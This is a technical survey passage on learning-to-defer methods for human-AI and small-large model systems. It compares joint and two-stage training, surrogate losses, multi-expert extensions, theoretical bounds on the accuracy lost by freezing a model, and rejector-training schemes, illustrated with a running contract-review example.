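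The correct class still has the highest output, so the loss remains consistent, and with unlimited data the network would find that class. With a finite training set, the network can confuse a class at 0.10 with one at 0.009 much more easily than 1 with 0. Narasimhan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on CIFAR-100, with a small network (ResNet-8) as the predictor and a larger one (ResNet-32) as the expert. They trained the small network with the softmax loss at costs from 0 to 1. Once the cost was above zero, the network underfit, and its accuracy fell significantly even on its training images. Its outputs also became steadily more uniform as the cost rose.

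In further tests with experts that knew only some of the classes, the joint losses did worst when the penalty for deferring was high and the system should rarely defer. In those cases, the predictor and expert together were significantly less accurate than the same small network trained in the ordinary way and used alone.

Mozannar and Sontag's original version is somewhat less vulnerable, because it computes the highest possible cost separately for each case, so the smoothing remains only where the expert is wrong. The benefit is limited, since the system most needs a good predictor on those cases. The one-versus-all loss with a fixed cost also trains the network to treat wrong classes as partly correct, and Narasimhan and colleagues observed similar underfitting. To avoid this, they train with c = 0 and introduce the cost afterwards, with the predictor fixed.

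### Repairing the joint losses

The smoothing occurs because the formula gives a larger penalty when a case is deferred and the expert is wrong than when the predictor is wrong. If the penalty for deferring never exceeds 1, the wrong classes get no weight. Later losses by Mao and colleagues assume this limit, which a developer can meet by rescaling the penalties, for example to 0.9 for an expert's mistake and 0.1 for the consultation. Rescaling changes the objective, so that the expert's mistakes count for slightly less than the predictor's.

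Another fix keeps the original objective. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 loss that removes the smoothing term by using the network's own intermediate predictions during training. It is still a one-stage method.

Other work addressed the gap between consistency and real model families. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) considers the favourable situation in which some predictor and rejector in the chosen family make no errors together. Minimising a good surrogate over that family should then find an error-free pair, a property called realizable consistency. Neither the softmax loss nor the one-versus-all loss has it. The paper proposes

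$$-2 \log\big(q_y + \mathbf{1}[e(x) = y]\; q_\perp\big)$$

When the expert is right, this loss is low if the network puts its probability on the correct class, on "defer", or on any mixture of the two. Once the network is confident about deferring such a case, the class scores hardly affect the loss, so the case does little to train the predictor. The predictor may then have a high error rate across a large part of the data. *Who Should Predict?* therefore offers a version that adds ordinary cross-entropy on all cases. This version lets deferred cases help train the predictor, which is useful when data are scarce, but it loses realizable consistency.

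Whether the unmixed loss was also consistent in the usual sense remained open until Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They start by rewriting the deferral loss on one case. If C is the total cost of deferring it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss equals

$$C \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{not the correct class}] + (1 - C) \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{neither the correct class nor ``defer''}]$$

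Replacing the two indicators with smooth functions gives a family of surrogates. Some have both kinds of consistency for any deferral cost. One of these is based on the mean absolute error and uses 1 − q in place of −log q.

### Several experts

To handle several experts, the usual extension of the softmax loss adds a "defer" output for each one and rewards deferring to any expert who is right. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor then underfits even when c is zero. The ideal output for class k is P(y = k | x) divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With 20 experts who are each right 80% of the time, a label with probability 1 has an ideal output of 1/17, or about 0.06.

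For each case, their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only the correct expert with the highest current score, so the divisor never exceeds 2. They tested it on ImageNet with simulated experts who each specialised in different dog breeds, so that every added expert brought new knowledge. The table shows the whole system's error rate in percent.

| Loss | 4 experts | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 42.7 | 48.0 |
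| Softmax with PiCCE | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| One-versus-all | 45.8 | 66.6 |
| One-versus-all with PiCCE | 42.4 | 42.3 |

The pattern also appeared with real annotators. On MiceBone, an image dataset, going from two annotators to eight raised the softmax loss's error from 15.2% to 16.7% but lowered PiCCE's from 15.2% to 13.4%.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* argues that PiCCE creates a new problem. Because the outputs must add up to 1, raising one correct expert's score lowers the scores of the other correct experts. An expert whose score starts slightly higher stays ahead, and the others may never recover. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that several experts got right.

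The same paper finds a trade-off in every other loss it examines. In one refinement of the softmax, errors in the experts' scores leak into the training of the class scores, and this worsens as the number of experts grows. A 2025 loss by Mao and colleagues has formal consistency guarantees, but it gives only a weak training signal when the network is far from the right answer. On CIFAR-10, the predictor trained with it ended at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes.

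The paper's own proposal gives the classes an ordinary softmax and each expert a separate yes-or-no output. With t_j equal to 1 if expert j was right and 0 otherwise, u_j the estimated probability of that, J the number of experts and λ a weight, the loss is

$$-\log q_y \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \big[t_j \log u_j + (1 - t_j)\log(1 - u_j)\big]$$

On CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts, the system reached 91.9% accuracy, against 90.8% for the classifier alone and 85.9% for PiCCE.

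This loss trains the class scores as if there were no experts, so the predictor adapts to the expert only through layers that the two parts share. It was the most successful joint loss in that comparison, even though it largely removes this adaptation, which is the main reason for training jointly. The result behaves much like a well-trained classifier with a set of expert models beside it. That is encouraging for developers who cannot retrain, although the comparison used small image tasks and was run by the people who proposed the method.

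Researchers are still extending joint training. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025), for instance, trains a predictor together with a rule that can consult several experts on the same case.

### One-stage training of language models

In *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, Wang, Augenstein and colleagues at Google (2024) take a step towards joint training. They train the small model in a cascade while taking into account the abilities of the larger model behind it, and report a better trade-off between quality and cost on more than 60 language tasks.

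In *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer and to defer in the same run. Their predictors are Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, and the expert is DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The small model works on a problem and then outputs either an answer or a request for help from the expert, so the predictor and rejector share all their weights.

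The surrogate losses above don't fit a model that writes long solutions, so Fang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model earns a reward α_a for answering correctly itself. It earns a smaller reward α_c for calling for help, but only if the large model then answers correctly. With these rewards alone, calling for help has the higher expected reward when α_c · p_e(x) is greater than α_a · p_h(x). The difference between the rewards thus acts as a penalty for deferring, though it applies only when the large model succeeds. A separate constraint limits how often the model may call for help.

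In each round the small model writes a group of G responses to the same problem. Training then follows the gradient

$$\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (R_i - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where R_i is the reward of response i, R̄ the average reward of the group, and π_θ(y_i | x) the probability that the model writes response y_i. Responses that did better than the group average become more likely.

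Without intervention, this process can collapse into always calling the large model or never calling it. Early in training the small model solves few problems, so most rewards come from calls, and it may stop learning to solve anything itself. Fang and colleagues counter this by building each batch from problems that the small model solved at least once, plus a limited number that only the large model could solve. A comparison run that used the same rewards with a more standard algorithm ended up calling the large model on about 60% of problems, twice the 30% allowed in most of the experiments.

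With calls to DeepSeek-R1 capped at 30%, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained jointly with its deferral rule solved 79.5% of a set of mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1's help. A model that was tuned first and given a separate router afterwards reached 69.4%. Joint training may not explain the whole difference, because the separate router was a small classifier that saw only the problem, while the jointly trained model could attempt a solution before deciding whether to call DeepSeek-R1.

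The method also requires full access to the small model's weights and problems whose answers a program can check. Fang and colleagues list open-ended tasks as a limitation, since someone would first have to build a reliable measure of quality for them.

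## How much accuracy is lost by leaving the model fixed

Retraining the contract model in the example above raised the combined score only from 0.76 to 0.778, but the loss from leaving a model fixed can be much larger. Suppose the same network could also learn to be right on 55% of short contracts and 95% of long ones. This version scores 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.71 alone, less than the fixed model's 0.74, so ordinary training would not select it. With deferral, the human takes the short contracts, which are then worth 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87 each, and the model keeps the long ones, for a combined score of 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.902.

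A more capable network might be right on 90% of short contracts and 95% of long ones. It scores 0.92 alone, and deferral can't improve that score because the human is only 0.02 more accurate on short contracts and each consultation carries a penalty of 0.05. If the network can't exceed these accuracies on either kind of contract, ordinary training and joint training both end at 0.92.

| Model | Right on short | Right on long | Score alone | Best rule defers | Score with deferral |
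|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 90% | 50% | 0.74 | Long | 0.76 |
| Same network, retrained | 55% | 95% | 0.71 | Short | 0.902 |
| More capable network | 90% | 95% | 0.92 | None | 0.92 |

Even a developer who can retrain the first model may not reach the second, because training changes the weights in small steps and the models in between can be worse than both. For example, one model on the straight line between the two is right on 86.5% of short contracts and 54.5% of long ones. The human is more accurate by over 0.05 on both kinds, so the best rule defers every contract, and the score drops to 0.742. Joint training that starts from the fixed model would more likely move towards the version that scores 0.778.

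### When a better model must exist

The gradient argument by Okati and colleagues, described in the previous section, leads to a precise condition. Let θ₀ be the weights with the lowest loss when the model handles every case, and let V be the set of cases that the best deferral rule for this model sends to the expert. If

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[x \in V]\;\nabla_\theta\,\ell(h_\theta(x), y)\big]_{\theta = \theta_0} \neq 0$$

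then some other weights, combined with their own best rule, have a strictly lower deferral loss. Most models that can't fit all their data probably meet this condition, because it would take a coincidence for the gradients to cancel within the deferred cases alone.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it detects only improvements that begin with a small step. A model could have a zero gradient on both groups and still be much worse than a very different model, like the one that is right on 95% of long contracts. The condition also doesn't measure how large the improvement is. In the S-curve experiment by Okati and colleagues, adding the best rule to the fixed model gave three quarters of the total improvement, and retraining the model gave the rest.

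### The worst case

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) derive bounds on the loss of accuracy in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*. They consider tasks with two possible labels and no deferral cost, where the predictor comes from a class of functions H and the rejector from a class R. They measure the richness of a class by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of points on which its functions can produce every possible labelling. For straight lines that divide a plane, d is 3.

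Let ĥ be the function in H that is most accurate alone and r̂ the best rejector for it, and let (h\*, r\*) be the best pair. For any two classes, some combination of data and expert makes the gap between the two systems as large as it can be. Δ is the smallest that this worst-case gap can be among all pairs of classes with the given dimensions:

$$\Delta = \inf_{H,\,R}\;\sup_{\text{data, expert}} \big[L(\hat h, \hat r) - L(h^*, r^*)\big], \qquad \frac{1}{d(H) + 1} \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \frac{d(R)}{d(H)}$$

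With d(H) = 100 and d(R) = 5, Δ would lie between about 0.01 and 0.05.

The construction behind the lower bound can be illustrated with straight-line classifiers. Four kinds of case sit at the corners of a square, with the label "yes" at two opposite corners and "no" at the other two. A line can classify any three corners correctly but never all four. Each corner holds about a quarter of the cases, corner A slightly more and corner D slightly less, and the expert is wrong only on D. Ordinary training produces a model that misclassifies D, because D is the rarest. The model and the expert are then both wrong on D, so no rejector can bring the loss below about 1/4. Joint training can instead produce a model that misclassifies only A and send those cases to the expert, for a loss of zero.

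Charusaie and colleagues state this lower bound for every pair of classes, which is slightly too strong. Their proof requires a set of d(H) + 1 labelled points such that the class can fit any d(H) of them but not all of them, and some classes have no such set. One example is the class of functions that can assign any labels to d chosen points but must output "no" everywhere else. The most accurate function in this class is also the best choice at each point separately, so fixing it loses nothing. The bound does hold for linear classifiers with linear rejectors, so for some data and some expert, the fixed design loses at least 1/(d(H) + 1) with these classes.

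The upper bound applies far less widely, because it is guaranteed only for the most favourable pair of classes, and the proof uses a pair that nobody would deploy. Its predictors answer "yes" on at most d(H) individual points and "no" on everything else, and its rejectors can defer at most d(R) points. Deferring a point frees one "yes" answer for another point. The fixed predictor already answers "yes" on the d(H) most valuable points, so each freed answer gains at most 1/d(H), and the total gain is at most d(R)/d(H). Real neural networks work differently, and the theorem doesn't limit how much accuracy they can lose, however large d(H) is.

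### Experiments with small classifiers

In an experiment by Charusaie and colleagues, the accuracy advantage of joint training over two-stage training shrank as the predictor grew. They used CIFAR-10 and a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. They trained predictors of eight sizes, with between one and 100 channels in each of two convolutional layers, and repeated the process ten times. The two-stage system trained the predictor for accuracy and a second network to predict the expert's errors, then compared the two networks' confidences to decide when to defer. The joint system used a weighted version of the softmax loss.

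This does not really test the upper bound. The rejector stayed the same size throughout, about as large as the largest predictor, so if the number of parameters stands in for d, the ratio d(R)/d(H) never fell much below 1. Charusaie and colleagues also deliberately kept the networks simple, because more complex ones easily reach nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which leaves almost no difference to measure.

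In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) had already compared the two designs on answers from real people. In one task, volunteers sorted galaxies into five classes. The networks trained on 10,000 galaxies, and the correct answer for each was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers. In the other task, pathologists under time pressure examined 127 slides for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. A pathologist with unlimited time provided the correct answers.

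One method estimates the value of asking the human. It uses three networks. The first predicts the correct answer from image features, the second predicts what the human would say, and the third predicts the correct answer from both the features and the human's answer. The system asks the human when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and it may then overrule the human, which an ordinary deferral rule never does. The fixed version trains each network separately, while the joint version trains all three to minimise the errors plus the cost of asking.

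The table shows the relative reduction in total loss with joint training, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.09 is 10%. Each entry is the average over penalties for asking between 0 and 0.2, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Network | Equal error costs | Missed cancers count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 1 layer | 38.9% (21.8 to 73.3) | – |
| Galaxies | 2 layers, 50 units | 9.0% (2.1 to 14.0) | – |
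| Galaxies | 2 layers, 100 units | 8.9% (−1.1 to 13.5) | – |
| Slides | 1 layer | 4.5% (−3.1 to 10.4) | 5.1% (−1.3 to 15.2) |
| Slides | 2 layers, 20 units | 1.8% (0.3 to 2.7) | 1.9% (−0.8 to 4.9) |
| Slides | 2 layers, 50 units | under 0.1% (0.0 to 2.3) | 1.7% (−0.7 to 2.3) |

The smallest networks gained most on both tasks. Unequal error costs also increased the average gain for every network, though usually only slightly. Wilder and colleagues' explanation is that when a model must choose which errors to avoid, it helps to account for the ones the human would catch. All the differences on the galaxy task were statistically significant, but some on the cancer task, which had only 127 slides, were not.

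The results were less consistent for a simpler method that learns directly when to defer. On the galaxies, joint training reduced the loss by 10–15% with one layer but by 29% with two, the opposite of the usual trend. On the slides, it reduced the loss by up to 15% with 20 units. With 50 units it made no difference, except that it reduced the loss by up to 10% when missed cancers counted double.

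Wilder and colleagues also compared where the fixed and jointly trained models made errors. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides, and two image features were enough to identify this group. The fixed model had an error rate of 29% in the group, while the jointly trained model made no errors there. However, the jointly trained model made more errors in another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Overall, joint training reduced the total loss by only 2%.

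### How much of the difference comes from fixing the model

A two-stage system's score also depends on how good its rejector is, and a poor rejector can make the accuracy lost by freezing the model look larger than it is. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) compared the designs on text fragments from biomedical journals, with real annotators as the experts. The training data recorded whether the chosen action was right, but not what the right action would have been. Each correct decision on the roughly 300 test fragments earned a reward of 1, minus the cost of the human if a human made it.

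| Cost of asking | Human alone | Model alone | Two-stage | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 231.3 | 237.5 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 |

When asking the human was free, the two-stage system scored almost 19 points less than the joint one. Fixing the model caused none of that loss, because a rejector that always deferred would have matched the human's 250.3. At a cost of 0.05, always deferring would have scored 235.3, so the fixed model accounts for at most 2.2 points of the joint system's 6.2-point lead. The rest came from a rejector that left nearly everything to the model. At a cost of 0.1, the table doesn't show how much of the joint system's 8.7-point lead came from each source. Gao and colleagues used small three-layer networks, which the earlier experiments suggest benefit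 relatively more from joint training.

Joint training can also fall short of the best achievable accuracy, and comparing a fixed model against it then understates the accuracy lost by fixing the model. *Who Should Predict?* proves that finding a good predictor and rejector can be hard even when both are linear. Even if some linear pair makes no errors, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. In ordinary linear classification, by contrast, linear programming quickly finds a perfect classifier if one exists.

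The paper also measures the shortfall on noisy synthetic data. With 1,000 cases, the best possible pair had a test error of 7.5%. A slow, exact search for the pair with the fewest training errors reached 11.2%, and the paper's own surrogate loss reached 17.8%. The best of the older methods, which included joint losses and a two-stage one, reached 21.4%. A developer who compared only the older methods would have concluded that leaving the model fixed lost little or no accuracy, although a much better pair existed.

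### When few cases have the expert's answer

Joint training requires the expert's answer for each training case. Most datasets contain only the correct answers, and collecting an individual doctor's opinion on every image is expensive. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) describes the choice between joint training and leaving the model fixed as a trade-off between model flexibility and sample efficiency.

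Charusaie and colleagues analyse this with two sets of data: n_l cases with both the correct answer and the expert's, and n_u cases with only the correct answer. Their two-stage method trains the predictor on the n_u cases and the rejector on the n_l cases. Their joint method trains both on the n_l cases alone. For each method they bound how far the deferral loss can exceed the best possible value. The important difference is in the term for the predictor:

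$$\text{two-stage: } \mathfrak{R}_{n_u}(H) \qquad\qquad \text{joint: } \mathfrak{R}_{n_l}(H)$$

Here ℜₙ(H) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in H can fit random labels on n cases. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so if only one case in a hundred has an expert's answer, this term is about ten times smaller for the two-stage method.

The result has two limits. It assumes that H contains the best possible classifier, which is the case most favourable to two-stage training because joint training could not produce a better system even with unlimited data. The rejector must also still learn from the n_l cases, so the number of expert answers needed to reach a given small error grows at the same rate in both designs.

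The experimental results match the analysis. Charusaie and colleagues provided expert answers for only a random part of the CIFAR-10 training images, and repeated the draw ten times. When most of the images had no expert answer, the two-stage system was more accurate than the jointly trained one. They also tried training the network first on all the images to predict the correct class, then jointly on those with expert answers. This was more accurate than joint training alone but still less accurate than the two-stage system when expert answers were scarce.

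Another option is to choose which cases to show the expert. Charusaie and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps a set of candidate models of the expert's errors and asks the expert about cases on which the candidates disagree. The resulting model predicts the expert's errors on the remaining cases, so joint training can use the whole dataset. In a small synthetic test, the algorithm needed fewer expert answers than either standard design to reach a similar error. Its guarantee requires that an error-free pair exists and that the expert's errors are perfectly predictable from the case, though real experts are rarely that predictable.

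The advantage of the two-stage approach is especially large for a frozen pretrained model. Its developer has already trained it on an enormous amount of data without expert answers, and the company that adds deferral needs those answers only for the rejector.

### Large pretrained models

At first sight, the results suggest that fixing a foundation model loses almost no accuracy. Such a model can have billions of parameters, while the rejector may be tiny. Soen and colleagues use one with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. The ratio d(R)/d(H) would then be close to zero. In the image experiments, the accuracy loss was also mostly smaller with larger predictors.

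This argument has a gap beyond the narrow reach of the upper bound. The theorem compares joint training with ĥ, the most accurate predictor in its class *for the task at hand*. A general pretrained model need not be that predictor. Its developer trained it on many kinds of text and may never have shown it a contract like the company's. If h₀ is the pretrained model and r₀ its best rejector, the full loss from leaving it fixed has two parts:

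$$L(h_0, r_0) - L(h^*, r^*) = \underbrace{L(h_0, r_0) - L(\hat h, \hat r)}_{\text{not trained for the task}} + \underbrace{L(\hat h, \hat r) - L(h^*, r^*)}_{\text{not trained for the expert}}$$

The theorem concerns only the second part, on the right. Large capacity can make that part vanish while leaving the first unchanged. Suppose that the fixed contract model is a large general model, and that training it on the company's own contracts would raise its accuracy on long ones from 50% to 95% without lowering it on short ones. Leaving the model fixed then loses 0.92 − 0.76 = 0.16 in accuracy. This loss is entirely in the first part, and ordinary fine-tuning with no knowledge of the human would recover it.

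The size of the first part depends on the task. *L2D-Clinical*, which studies the classification of medical texts, finds that general-purpose language models do better on some texts, while BERT models (much smaller language models) fine-tuned for the task do better on others. So we can't assume that a general model makes the best possible predictions just because it is large.

One step in the proof by Charusaie and colleagues doesn't require the fixed predictor to be optimal, which makes it useful here. Take the best pair (h\*, r\*) and replace h\* with h₀, but keep the same rejector. The deferred cases contribute exactly as much as before, so the loss can rise only on the kept cases. Choosing the best rejector for h₀ can only help. Therefore

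$$L(h_0, r_0) - L(h^*, r^*) \;\le\; \Pr[r^*(x) = 0]\,\big(\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon^*\big)$$

where ε₀ and ε\* are the error rates of h₀ and h\* on the cases that the best pair keeps. The bound needs no VC dimension and also holds with a deferral cost.

In the contract example, the retrained network with a 5% error rate on long contracts keeps only those, which are 40% of the total. The fixed model's error rate on them is 50%, so the loss is at most 0.4 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.18. The actual loss is 0.142, because the fixed model's rejector can switch to deferring the long contracts.

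A developer can't know h\* and r\*, but can often make a rough guess. If the best system would keep 80% of the cases, and retraining could lower the error rate on them from 5% to 3% at most, leaving the model fixed loses at most 0.016. This amount also can't exceed the fixed system's current deferral loss, so a system that is already very accurate and rarely defers has little to gain from retraining, whatever the size of its model.

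The number of parameters is a poor guide to the capacity of a model that still makes many errors. *Who Should Predict?* points out that developers increasingly train only the last layer of a pretrained network. The predictor is then a linear function of fixed features, so with 1,000 features and two classes, d(H) is about 1,000 even if the network has billions of weights. A network large enough to gain nothing from joint training on small images may also still be too limited for difficult legal or medical questions, and developers add deferral mainly where the model still fails. Such limits may partly explain the lead that joint training gave Fang and colleagues' small language models on mathematics problems.

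A developer who can't train any weights may still be able to choose between several fixed models, or between several prompts for the same one. Developers usually choose the option that is most accurate on its own, which in the contract example would be the model that scores 0.74 alone and 0.76 with deferral. If they compared the options using the best deferral rule for each, they would instead choose the model that scores 0.71 alone and 0.902 with the human's help.

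## Training a rejector on top of a fixed model

To decide when to defer, a developer with a frozen model has to estimate where the expert does better. The estimate comes from a sample of cases with three known answers: the correct one, the model's and the expert's. Most methods turn such a sample into a rejector in the same five steps:

1. Run the frozen model on labelled cases that it did not see in training, and store its answers and, if possible, its probabilities.
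2. Collect the expert's answers to the same cases.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong, and compute a training target from the marks.
4. Fit a small model, the rejector, that predicts this target from information available before any deferral.
5. Choose a threshold, and defer a new case when the rejector's output passes it.

The cases in step 1 must be new to the model because a network usually makes far fewer errors on its own training data. A rejector fitted to that data would keep too many cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues held back 5,000 images for this purpose on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 on ImageNet. Their rejector uses only the ten highest probabilities from the small network, the entropy of those outputs (a measure of how spread out they are) and the predicted class. It has two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units, and training takes a few minutes.

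In the contract example, suppose the company has 1,000 held-out contracts, each with a correct answer and a reviewer's answer. These invented counts match the accuracies used so far:

| Contracts | Both right | Only model right | Only human right | Both wrong | Human's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 short | 500 | 40 | 52 | 8 | 12 / 600 = 0.02 |
| 400 long | 130 | 70 | 110 | 90 | 40 / 400 = 0.10 |

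### Cases where exactly one of the two is right

If consultations are free, most of these contracts tell the rejector nothing. When model and human are both right, the loss is 0 whoever answers, and when both are wrong it is 1. The deferral loss is therefore

$$L(h, r) = \Pr[\text{both wrong}] + \Pr[\text{exactly one is right, and } r \text{ picks the other}]$$

The rejector can't change the first term. The second term counts a yes-or-no classifier's errors on the cases where only the model or only the expert is right, and the correct label is "defer" when the expert is right. A developer can train any standard classifier on these cases and discard the rest. In this example, 272 of the 1,000 contracts remain. The expert is right on 52 of the 92 short ones and 110 of the 180 long ones, so the classifier defers both kinds, which is correct at c = 0.

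When c is positive, the discarded cases matter again. When only one of the two is right, it is the human 57% of the time on short contracts and 61% on long ones. But such cases make up only 15% of short contracts, against 45% of long ones, so the human's overall advantage is five times as large on long contracts. To include c, the developer can keep all the cases and weight each by what a wrong decision would lose. A case that only the human gets right is labeled "defer", with weight 1 − c. All others are labeled "keep", with weight 1 + c if only the model is right and c if both are right or both wrong. At c = 0.05, the weights on short contracts add up to 67.4 for keeping and 49.4 for deferring. On long contracts they add up to 84.5 and 104.5, so the classifier defers only the long contracts, as the best rule does.

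### Predicting the size of the gap

A rejector that estimates the gap itself can handle any c without retraining. Jitkrittum and colleagues compare three regression targets, where g(x) is the rejector's output and q_h and q_e are the probabilities that the two models report:

| Name | Target | Training loss | Defer when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | **1**[expert right] − **1**[model right] | squared error | g(x) > c |
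| Diff-Prob | q_e(y) − q_h(y), for the correct answer y | absolute error | g(x) > c |
| MaxProb | the expert's highest probability | squared error | g(x) − max q_h > c |

The Diff-01 target is 1, 0 or −1 on each case, and its average given x is p_e(x) − p_h(x), which the best rule compares with c. Predicting this average minimizes squared error. Diff-01 also works with human experts, since it needs only their answers.

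The other two targets require an expert that outputs probabilities. Diff-Prob replaces the jumps between −1 and 1 with a finer measure, although training with absolute error makes the rejector predict the median difference rather than the average. MaxProb doesn't use the correct answer, so a developer could fit it on unlabelled cases. However, it relies on the expert's confidence, which can be high on cases outside the expert's field, as it was for the network trained only on dogs.

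### Estimating the expert's errors separately

Narasimhan and colleagues propose a method called threshold correction that trains nothing about the model. It takes the model's own probabilities π_k(x) at face value, estimates the expert's probability of error ε(x), and defers when

$$1 - \max_k \pi_k(x) \;\ge\; \varepsilon(x) + c$$

The left side is the model's uncertainty about its answer, and the right side is the expected loss of deferring. A plain confidence threshold is the special case where ε(x) is constant.

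In their version, one network produces both estimates. Its loss adds the usual cross-entropy for the classes to a binary loss for whether the expert is right. When the model is frozen, the cross-entropy term is constant, so the developer only has to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether the expert is right. The developer can then change c without refitting the classifier.

The formula's weakness is its left side, which relies on the model's reported confidence. If the contract model reports 95% confidence on long contracts but is right only half the time, the formula never defers them, because the model's estimated error rate of 0.05 is below the human's error rate of 0.40. Diff-01 avoids this problem because it is trained on the model's actual errors.

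### Training the decision directly

The second method of Narasimhan and colleagues skips the probabilities and trains a score r(x) whose sign gives the decision, with positive values meaning "defer". If C is the full penalty for deferring a case, which is c plus 1 if the expert is wrong, the loss on that case is

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{model wrong}]\;\phi(r(x)) + C\,\phi(-r(x)), \qquad \phi(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$$

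The first term raises the score when the model made an error, and the second lowers it in proportion to what deferring would have lost. With unlimited data, the rejector's implied probability of "defer" is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-r(x)}} = \frac{1 - p_h(x)}{(1 - p_h(x)) + (1 - p_e(x) + c)}$$

This value exceeds one half exactly when the model's expected loss is higher than the expected loss of deferring. It is 0.53 for long contracts and 0.43 for short ones. The cost c appears only in the rejector's loss, so it can't cause underfitting as it does in one-stage training. However, changing c requires refitting the rejector.

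Mao and colleagues extend direct training to several experts, using the added scores described earlier. Option 0 is the model, scored by its highest class score, and options 1 to J are the experts. Writing q_j for the softmax output of option j and C_j for the penalty for deferring to expert j, the loss is

$$-\mathbf{1}[\text{model right}]\,\log q_0 \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} (1 - C_j)\,\log q_j$$

They also give a version with a separate rejector, which sets the score of option 0 to zero. This version doesn't need the class scores, so it suits a model behind an API.

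In their experiments, the predictor was a very small network, ResNet-4, and the rejector was another network of the same size. The experts were ResNets with 10, 16 and 28 layers. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in percent. In the rows with a fixed cost, each consultation cost 0.10 to 0.14 on SVHN and 0.30 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10, with larger experts costing more.

| Dataset | Fixed cost | Model alone | 1 expert | 2 experts | 3 experts |
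|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | No | 91.12 | 91.85 | 92.77 | 93.30 |
| SVHN | Yes | 91.12 | 91.66 | 92.05 | 92.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 70.56 | 72.63 | 75.84 | 77.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 70.56 | 71.73 | 72.31 | 72.42 |

Each added expert helped, but only in comparison with the model working without experts. When consultations are free, the developer could instead send every image to the strongest expert, and these figures don't show whether the trained rejector did better than that.

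### A disagreement about existing models

Narasimhan and colleagues present their rejector loss as valid for "any base classifier". The formula supports this claim, because it needs only a record of the model's errors, which a developer can collect for any model. Mao and colleagues nevertheless state that the earlier post-hoc methods, including those of Narasimhan and colleagues, don't apply to an existing predictor that comes from standard training.

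The disagreement probably arose from how they tested the method. They trained the base model with a joint loss at c = 0 before freezing it, so it had already learned from the expert's answers. Mao and colleagues instead started from a classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Their objection applies to that two-step procedure, but not to the loss used in its second step.

With one expert, the two losses are almost the same. They differ only by a multiple of φ(r) + φ(−r), which doesn't change when r changes sign and so favours neither decision. In practice, one loss uses the errors of the model and expert as weights, and the other uses their successes. With the first, the rejector therefore learns little from cases that both get right, and with the second, it learns little from cases that both get wrong.

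### Density-ratio losses

Soen and colleagues derive a family of losses differently, by reweighting the data. One reweighted version makes cases the model handles well more common while staying reasonably close to the original data, and a second does the same for the expert. A case should go to the expert if it is more common in the expert's version than in the model's. The ratio of the two frequencies is the density ratio.

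Nobody has to compute this ratio. It is enough to train a score s(x) that tells the two versions apart. Each case enters the training set twice, once as an example of the model's version and once as an example of the expert's, with weights that depend on how well each did. With squared error the loss on one case is

$$e^{-\ell_h/\gamma}\,(s(x) - 1)^2 + e^{-\ell_e/\gamma}\,(s(x) + 1)^2$$

where ℓ_h and ℓ_e are the losses of model and expert, and γ is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the weights respond to them. The rule defers cases with low scores. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and γ is 0.5, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one about 0.14. The developer can move the threshold to reach another deferral rate without retraining, but a new γ requires a new fit.

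As γ approaches zero, the best score becomes

$$s(x) = \frac{p_h(x) - p_e(x)}{p_h(x) + p_e(x)}$$

The numerator is the gap with its sign reversed, as in Diff-01, but the denominator makes the score a relative gap, which can change the order of deferral. Suppose the expert raises accuracy from 10% to 15% on one kind of case and from 70% to 85% on another. The scores are −0.20 and −0.10, so the rule defers the first kind before the second, although deferring the second corrects three times as many errors per case. A higher temperature weakens this effect. With right-or-wrong losses, the order is still wrong at γ = 0.5 but correct at γ = 1. Soen and colleagues also show that using different temperatures for the model and the expert can remove the distortion for a given c.

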